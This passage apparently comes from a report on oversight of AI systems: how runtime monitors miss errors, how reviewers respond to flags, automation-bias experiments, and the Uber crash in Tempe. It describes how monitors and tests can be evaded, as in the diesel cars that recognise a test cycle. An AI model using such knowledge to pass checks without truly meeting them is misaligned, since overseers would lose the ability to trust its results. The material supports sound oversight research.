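An error can also prevent its own discovery. If the system scores everyone from Alexa's institution too low, none of them get in, so none can prove the scores wrong. Retraining on the results of admitted students doesn't help, because the new data include no one from that institution. In Bollig's example, this fault leaves no trace unless a reviewer like Unica steps in.

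Medicine has a similar problem when the response to an alert changes the outcome. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient stays well, the alert may have saved the patient or been a false alarm. Evaluators will underrate a useful monitor if they count all such cases as false alarms, or overrate a useless one if they count them all as successes.

An institution can get some of the missing outcomes by making some decisions at random. Suppose the university also admits 50 randomly chosen applicants from those it rejected, and 10 of them do well. This suggests that it would otherwise have overlooked about 20% of the 3,596, or some 700 people, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 400 to 1,200. The estimate is imprecise, but without the random admissions the number could be anything from 0 to 3,596. However, the other 40 may spend years on a programme that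 doesn't suit them. A bank could probably afford to make a few loans at random, but a hospital can't withhold treatment from patients who seem to need it just to find out whether its alerts are right.

### Correct verdicts on the wrong question

Even with every outcome available, a monitor can check a system only against the criteria people have specified. Suppose the university defines a successful student as one who finishes within four years, and the monitor correctly reports that the scoring system predicts this accurately. Students who take longer because of parental leave count as failures, however good their research is. The system therefore learns to give low scores to people who resemble them, and does so more reliably as its accuracy improves. More data and a better monitor would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the definition of success.

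The manipulated diesel cars passed their emissions test for a similar reason. The result was correct for the test's one speed profile, but the public wanted to know about emissions on the road. A newer test cycle has since replaced the old one in many countries, though software could be written to recognise that too. Biewer and colleagues propose also requiring emissions to stay within set limits when a car is driven in a way that is close, but not identical, to a standard cycle. This makes cheating harder, but someone still has to decide what counts as close, and a car that cheats only when driven very differently would still pass.

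A monitor's verdict can depend on a requirement's wording as well as its meaning. Bauer and colleagues discuss a rule that, in effect, requires that at every moment either p holds or something impossible happens later. The impossible never happens, so the rule means that p must always hold. But some monitors report a violation only when the events so far contain a complete step-by-step explanation of it. For this rule, the explanation would have to include the impossible event failing to happen at every future moment, so these monitors would never report a violation. The monitor that Bauer and colleagues designed instead checks whether any possible continuation could satisfy the rule, so it reports the violation as soon as p fails.

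### The case for partial evidence

The alternatives to monitoring have gaps too. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained to be robust broke the rule about similar inputs less often in use than ordinary models, but still broke it a considerable number of times, which nobody would have noticed without a monitor. They note that methods that prove a network robust in advance usually fail on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons, while their own monitors worked on far larger ones. They recommend monitoring in addition to such methods.

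Evidence from a monitor can support a limited claim about a system, as long as whoever reports the evidence also states its scope. People who read "The monitor found no problems" may conclude that the system is safe. A more careful report would be: "On 3 March, a reviewer checked a random sample of 300 of the 8,860 unflagged outputs against the written criteria and found no violations. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of that day's unflagged outputs violated the criteria." A reader can see that this doesn't establish what happened on other days or whether the criteria are the right ones.

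The deployer can also use this estimate to decide whether to pay for more checks. An error rate of one per cent in the 8,860 unflagged outputs would mean about 89 errors a day. If each does €200 of harm, as in the earlier example, the total harm is probably no more than about €18,000 a day.

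## How reviewers respond to flags and to their absence

A monitor's result has no effect until someone acts on it, so the reviewer serves as a second detector. Like the monitor, reviewers let some bad outputs through and reject some good ones. Their rates of both errors depend partly on what the monitor shows them.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Two reviewers can disagree about an output because one of them sees the problem better, or because one of them needs less evidence to reject it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures these separately. Let H be the share of bad outputs that a reviewer rejects and F the share of acceptable outputs that she rejects. The course notes *Signal Detection Theory* give the usual formulas:

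d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64. d′ measures how well the reviewer tells bad outputs from good ones, and it is 0 if she rejects both equally often. Psychologists call this her sensitivity, whereas a monitor's sensitivity, as used so far, is only the share of bad outputs it flags, which corresponds to H. Her response bias, c, is positive if she is reluctant to reject and negative if she rejects readily.

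In the example with 10,000 outputs a day, the middle threshold produced 1,140 flags, 160 of which were correct. The table shows what three invented reviewers would do with them.

| Reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | Acceptable outputs rejected | d′ | c | Errors corrected | Good outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 80 | 49 |
| Neutral | 79% | 21% | 1.6 | 0 | 126 | 206 |
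| Suspicious | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 | 152 | 490 |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones. But about six in seven flags are false, so the neutral reviewer wrongly overturns more outputs than she corrects. If both mistakes do the same harm, only the reluctant reviewer is better than having no reviewer, and she corrects only 40% of the day's 200 errors. If an uncorrected error does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output, the suspicious reviewer does best.

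Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework because effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and features of the task, the system and the person can affect d′, c or both. The distinction between d′ and c matters when choosing a remedy. Telling a reviewer to be more careful may only make her reject more outputs, whether or not they are wrong, whereas better evidence can raise d′. Measuring only accuracy can hide this difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two interfaces can leave people equally accurate while changing how much evidence they require, and so which errors they make.

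Langer and colleagues say that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness. Whether Unica was right to question Alexa's score, for instance, depends on which differences between applicants justify different scores. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a deployer's overseer would have to consider EU non-discrimination law rather than adopt the provider's statistical measure of fairness, and that this law depends heavily on context and judicial intuition. This makes it hard to show that a machine unduly influenced the overseer, because people may disagree about what she should have decided without it.

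### Following a wrong verdict

Psychologists distinguish two errors that an automated aid can induce (reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, 2026). People commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid didn't point out. With a runtime monitor, a reviewer might overturn a correct output because of a false flag, or overlook a bad one because the monitor didn't flag it. Most experiments have tested advice on the case itself rather than flags from a separate monitor, so they are indirect evidence about monitors.

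Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both errors in a 1999 experiment. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments in front of them showed the correct information and they had learned that the instruments were always right.

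Experts can also follow wrong AI advice in their own work. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy, so the wrong ones may have lowered it by less than the full difference.

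Bauer cites another medical experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't show whether the assistance helped on balance, since the AI may have prevented more errors than it caused.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In many of the nine, paid online workers did tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. Working experts are probably harder to mislead than the average experiment suggests, but the mammogram results show that expertise alone is not enough protection.

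### When most flags are false

People also learn to ignore alarms when many of them are false. In an experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. Most of the others responded to all the alarms or to none.

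In the example above, only 14% of the flags are real, so a reviewer with this habit, known as probability matching, would examine one flag in seven. If she couldn't tell in advance which flags were real, she would come across about 22 of the 160 errors that the monitor had caught. Under the earlier assumptions about cost, all of the flags were worth reviewing.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the effects of false alarms and misses in an experiment where 32 students tracked a moving target while monitoring a system with an automated aid. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. They changed both how participants responded to alarms and how much they relied on the aid when it was silent, while misses seemed to affect only reliance on the silent aid. So a deployer that lowers the threshold to catch more errors may weaken the reviewer's response to correct flags,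 because a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. The earlier workload calculations left out this effect because they were based on the assumption that a reviewer examines the thousandth flag as carefully as the first.

### When no flag appears

The flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues also tested responses to events that the computer aid failed to flag. Participants with the aid responded correctly to these events 59% of the time. Those without it responded correctly 97% of the time, because they had to watch the instruments themselves.

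Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern in breast screening in 2004, in one of the closest tests of how people use flags. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that it had marked wrongly or not at all. Twenty readers saw the software's marks, and 19 others read the same mammograms without them. For cancers that the software had left unmarked, readers with the software detected about 21% and readers without it about 46%. The missing mark seems to have reassured them. (These were unusually difficult cases, so neither figure is typical of screening.)

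A lack of flags is most dangerous when the reviewer has to react quickly. The Parliament Magazine describes the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. No one can take over a car in that time, so the alert could have helped only an operator who was already watching the road.

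A system's good record makes this problem worse. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* connects the problem with the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over long periods of watching, and with Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators monitor a system less actively as it becomes more reliable. Operators may then be less able to detect or handle its rare failures.

### When errors are rare

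People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) repeated the comparison in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%.

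After later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed most of this effect to response bias. People who rarely find targets can still tell them from harmless objects about as well as people who find them often, but they require more evidence before reporting one. This is often sensible, since a vague shape in a suitcase almost never turns out to be a weapon, but it is a bad policy when a miss is far worse than a second look.

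A monitor can reduce this problem by concentrating errors in the outputs it flags. In the example, a reviewer who works through the flags meets an error seven times as often as one who reads outputs at random. Errors are even rarer among the unflagged outputs than overall. If the system improves until only 1.6% of flags mark real errors, the task of reviewing flags comes close to the condition in the baggage experiment where targets were rarest.

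### Does a person improve on the AI?

These mistakes could still be acceptable if people and AI together made fewer errors than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

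People and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g measures the difference in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers usually do, the loss was 0.27. Tasks that involved creating text or images showed a gain of 0.19, though it could have been due to chance.

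The results depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments they discuss found both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

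In the hotel task, people spoiled more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong ones, so they got 4 fewer cases right per 100 than the AI alone. In the bird task, they corrected more errors than they introduced and got 17 more cases right per 100 than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

This is awkward for oversight, because AI has improved greatly since 2023 and presumably now outperforms people at more of these tasks. Gaube and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing three increasingly demanding goals. A person can take over when the system reaches its limits, detect and override its errors, or work with it to outperform either alone. The meta-analysis tests only the last goal. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be useful if the errors she removes are much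 more harmful than the ones she adds, but this would need evidence.

A monitor might also create the favourable conditions. A system that beats the reviewer over all cases may still do worse than her on blurred scans or unusual CVs. If the monitor sends her mainly those, she will outperform the system on the cases she sees. More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis instead had a person make the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided parts of the task between people and AI in advance, and with so few results, their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

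Reviewers can also contribute when they know things the AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, additional patient information, or both. On average, the patient information improved their performance but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. But a radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their readings were independent.

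The finding that radiologists give AI advice too little weight on average doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment, because a radiologist can ignore good advice on one scan and follow bad advice on the next. She can't tell good advice from bad, and trusting the AI more or less overall would not give her that ability.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

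The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the experiment. They had added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and had decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had added well or repaid generously.

One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed the AI's grade for each of an applicant's characteristics.

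The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by following the recommendations every time.

The AI's influence was weak but still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

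So the reviewers failed to stop the AI's discrimination and added their own. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits how rarely they followed the AI, but their scepticism did little to help applicants whom the generic AI disadvantaged. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

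Other experiments have found much stronger influence. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one at the University of Washington, in which people repeatedly picked three of five candidates to interview. The researchers invented the recommendations and made them neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The headline of Norton (2026) gives the rate at which people followed biased advice: *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so nothing in their files contradicted a biased recommendation, whereas the European professionals could use differences in education, income and interview scores. Reviewers may therefore be least able to resist a biased system when applicants are closely matched.

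### Warnings, labels and the effort of correcting

If people trust an AI too much, the simplest remedy is to tell them that it makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples for them and mislabelled all ten in one group, each of which had a 60/40 split between the colours.

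In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of these ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that it was correct 80% of the time and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the task, by which time the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The uninformed students were misled even though they were aware that the AI made errors. They estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates.

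A general warning also reduced errors. In the second experiment, people who read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes misclassified about 17% of the affected samples, while those who didn't read this misclassified about 30%. The warning did not noticeably increase errors on the samples where the AI was right. But in the third experiment, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than those who had both the AI and the warning.

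The AI's influence also lasted after people stopped using it. When participants in the second experiment classified further samples alone, those who had received no warning still misclassified 24–31% of the affected kind, compared with 13–14% for those who had been warned. A reviewer who has worked with a biased system for months may therefore carry some of its bias into her own judgement.

The professionals in the hiring experiment had also received a warning, but it didn't make them follow the biased AI less than the fair one. One possible reason is that a single pair of applicants can't prove discrimination, whereas in the tissue task anyone could see from the picture that the AI was wrong. Another is that the professionals were paid for predicting performance, not for being fair.

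Labelling an output as coming from an AI can affect how well reviewers correct it, even when its content stays the same. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the wrong grade was too harsh, teachers' revised grades were 22% further from an objective rating with the AI label than with the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. In an earlier experiment led by Gaube, by contrast, wrong medical advice reduced accuracy whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI.

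According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers took part in the grading experiment. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Unlike the radiologists' experience, the teachers' ease with technology apparently didn't help them.

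Reviewers also correct less when correcting is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An interface in which "accept" takes one click and "reject" opens a form with six fields would push response bias in the wrong direction without anyone intending it. (A reviewer's time, authority and incentives matter for the same reason.)

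### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who reaches her own conclusion before seeing the machine's answer can compare the two. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar techniques, known as cognitive forcing, with 199 people. The techniques reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A deployer that chose its interface by user satisfaction might therefore pick a less effective one.

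Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice also makes automation bias measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes measuring it by counting how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. A log of final decisions alone can't separate these cases from those the reviewer would have got wrong without the advice.

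*Beyond AI advice* (2026) removes the advice altogether. The person and the AI judge each case independently, and a procedure combines their answers. This was more accurate than having the AI advise the person. It doesn't rely on people to recognise which advice is good, something the radiologists had trouble doing.

Independent judgement takes time because the reviewer has to work through the case from the beginning. With enough staff, that is feasible for 1,140 flagged outputs but not for 10,000. Monitors also make independence harder, because a reviewer who receives only flagged outputs knows that the monitor flagged each one, even if the screen hides it. To conceal this, the deployer would have to mix in some unflagged outputs, which would also show whether she is less careful when the monitor raises no flag.

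### Practising on real failures

Reviewers who have seen a system fail check it more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others only learned that it could. The first group later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but the training did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis.

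Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI fail at the start follow it less afterwards, but may then become too reluctant to use it. Seeing failures can therefore change how readily people follow an AI without making them better at recognising when it fails. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, argues that training should show people how and when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. The team is developing such a programme for teachers.

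For rare errors, practice has worked better than instructions. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in baggage-like pictures, and most failed. What helped was to interrupt the search with short sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. They then kept a better threshold for reporting targets when these became rare again. A deployer could do the same with past errors from its own log. (Known errors can also serve as a test of reviewers, which is a separate use.)

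### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

Confidence values are easy to display, but there is little evidence that they help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its output had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. The conformal prediction sets described earlier did make people more accurate. Reviewers can see from a short list of possible answers which alternatives to compare, which they can't see from a percentage alone.

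Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because a plausible reason may persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance only when using them to check the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, a route drawn through a complicated maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The fairness chart in the parole study by Daish and colleagues gave participants no such check, because it didn't show whether a particular recommendation was wrong.

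Too much explanation can also lead a reviewer to reject good work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five language models acting as reviewers. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The recommendations came with accounts, of varying length, of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. The models rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for the two most capable models barely changed.

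Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described greatly reduced these wrong rejections, though some remained. People may react differently from language models, but a human reviewer would presumably also struggle with a complaint about prices if she couldn't tell which restaurant it was about.

Reviewers tend to check everything when nothing indicates where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades and the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

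A monitor can point reviewers to such cases if the flag names a specific problem that they can check. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore has a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors. She can check a warning by comparing the recording with the transcript, so she doesn't have to trust one machine over another.

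## Conditions under which the reviewer can make a difference

A hiring manager who compares a recording with its transcript may find an error and still be unable to help the applicant, because the rejection has already gone out or her boss has told her to leave the scores alone. Sterz and colleagues define a reviewer as effective at reducing the risks from an AI system if and only if she meets four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

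### The four conditions

A reviewer has causal power if she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. How much power she needs depends on the system. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button, while in admissions it may be enough to overrule a score and report the problem to the provider. Options that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a complaint form that nobody reads, don't count. An unattractive option still counts if it works. For example, halting a whole production line is expensive, but it stops the robot.

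Epistemic access means that the reviewer understands enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. This can include social knowledge, like the facts about the two institutions that Unica needed in Alexa's case.

A reviewer has self-control if she can choose any of the actions open to her and then carry it out. She may lack it because she is severely short of sleep, has taken drugs, or has a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. Hitting a stop button by reflex still counts as a decision.

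Her intentions are fitting if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected. The table shows how each condition could be the only one missing in Alexa's case.

| Missing condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer sees that Alexa's score is unfair and corrects it, but the software sends out rejections based on the original scores. |
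| Epistemic access | She could correct the score and would like to, but the monitor shows only a red light, and she can't find out what is wrong. |
| Self-control | She knows that the score is unfair and wants to correct it, but someone threatens her to make her leave it alone. |
| Fitting intentions | She knows that the score is unfair and could easily correct it, but she doesn't want the university to admit people of colour. |

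*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to attacks on oversight. In practice, a reviewer rarely lacks only self-control, because exhaustion also makes them notice less.

Sterz and colleagues regard a competent person as someone who knows what to do and can do it. Competence therefore makes the four conditions easier to meet, but is not itself a fifth condition.

### Why three of the conditions amount to responsibility

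Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they could influence it, understood what they were doing and were in control of their actions. These are the first three conditions, so Sterz and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

The racist reviewer shows why the last condition has to be separate. She is fully responsible for Alexa's rejection, but she does nothing to reduce the risk of discrimination. A reviewer whose corrections never reach the software is not responsible for the rejection, even if she has good intentions. Several people can be responsible for the same outcome. If the university knew the software ignored corrections and could have repaired it, the university's managers would be responsible.

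Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when they have less choice. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten rounds, an alarm signalled a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Software greyed out some of the unsafe actions, leaving each participant six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

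People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. Those with one option could still reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

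The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they are. Still, the pattern fits the theory and suggests that a deployer can remove bad options without weakening reviewers' sense of responsibility, as long as they still have a real choice.

### What the conditions require of a design

To have causal power, a reviewer needs interventions of different sizes. Unica should be able to correct one score, hold back all scores for one institution, or stop the system. Stopping also has to leave things in a safe state, which cutting the power to a moving car would not do. In admissions, a safe state could mean no letters go out until someone restarts the process. Gaube and colleagues add that an intervention has to be practical as well as available. If stopping the system for an hour makes a hospital lose a day of appointments, staff will hesitate to stop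 it.

For epistemic access, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available and whether the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. A flag should therefore come with its reason and the data behind it. The display should also show what the monitor doesn't cover. Unica's display could include a line such as "This check compares similar applicants. It does not check whether grades were entered correctly." Without that line, the reviewer might take an unflagged score to mean that someone had checked the grades too.

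Self-control depends largely on how the employer organises the work. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, many participants tried to check every answer. One said the layout had brought back old habits from grading exams. Some participants felt bored, tired or useless. When the groups designed their own interfaces, two left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for each test so reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to judge every one. One of these two also separated finding errors from fixing them.

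Faas and colleagues recommend varied cases, a tolerable workload, some freedom over the order and method of checking, and contact with other reviewers. These conditions can conflict with accurate oversight. Some participants wanted the AI to appear as a friendly colleague, such as a dancing penguin, which might make the work more pleasant but also lead people to trust the AI too much. The workshops had only 12 participants and used paper prototypes, so they can provide ideas to try but can't show whether those ideas help reviewers find errors.

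Fitting intentions depend on incentives as well as character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people whose applications look weaker, her two duties conflict. Productivity targets can create a similar conflict by rewarding reviewers for accepting outputs quickly.

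Making reviewers justify their decisions may make them more careful, but a reviewer who has to write a report after every override, and fears that her reasons will sound weak, may let a bad output stand. An employer could require equally short reasons for accepting and overriding flagged outputs, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. It also has to avoid rewarding overrides as such, because reviewers with too little to do may override good outputs just to feel needed.

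### Working out a time budget

An intervention also has to come in time. A reviewer's spare time is

spare time = warning time − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

The warning time runs from the alert to the last moment at which an intervention would still work.

Suppose a recruitment agent waits 30 minutes before sending a rejection email that the monitor has flagged. The reviewer checks her queue every 20 minutes, needs six minutes to compare the CV with the agent's reasons, and takes one minute to cancel the email. In the worst case, she has 30 − (20 + 6 + 1) = 3 minutes to spare. If two flags arrive together, she has to finish the first before starting the second, so she would be ready to cancel the second email after 33 minutes, three minutes after it was sent.

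She would notice a flag after ten minutes on average, so this arrangement might work for weeks before the problem showed up in a busy hour. The employer could instead hold each flagged email until she has decided. In Baum and Laux's terms, she would then be a gate rather than a switch. If she was delayed, an applicant would wait longer but would not lose an interview because of it.

That solution works because an unsent email does little harm for a while. A car in traffic can't wait for a decision.

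### The fatal crash in Tempe

An Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian mentioned earlier, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

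At 44 miles per hour, the car needed about 70 feet to stop under full braking. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. To stop before reaching Herzberg, the operator therefore had to start braking at least 1.1 seconds before impact. The last column of the table is calculated from this figure.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Time left to start braking |
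|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar but classified her as a vehicle | 4.5 seconds |
| 3.9 | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane | 2.8 seconds |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | 1.5 seconds |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision, held back braking for a second and gave no alert | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | None |

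The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road.

The system held back braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system could check the danger or the operator could take over, but she got no alert when it began. When it ended, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also decided that the system should not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

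The operator still had the means to prevent the crash. Braking or turning the wheel would have given her control immediately, and she had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was coming out of a curve. But from 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was where a driver would normally look. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This estimate seems cautious, because the NTSB apparently subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time.

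The operator was looking down from six seconds before impact until one second before. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the driving time looking towards where she had put it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after.

When she looked up, she no longer had the causal power to stop the car in time. Until then, she had lacked epistemic access, partly because the system did not share what it had detected, but mainly because she was not watching the road. Her self-control is harder to judge. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue or drugs, but it calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and she had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Sterz and colleagues would say that a person lacks self-control if the job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive. But she put the phone in the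 car before the trip, which looks more like a choice, and one that doesn't fit a safety operator's role.

Whether she was responsible depends on which moment one applies the conditions to. One second before impact, she could not have prevented the crash. Earlier, she could have left the phone in her bag instead of putting it there, and company policy banned phone use while driving. The definition by Sterz and colleagues doesn't specify a moment, but one has to apply it to her earlier decisions to hold her responsible.

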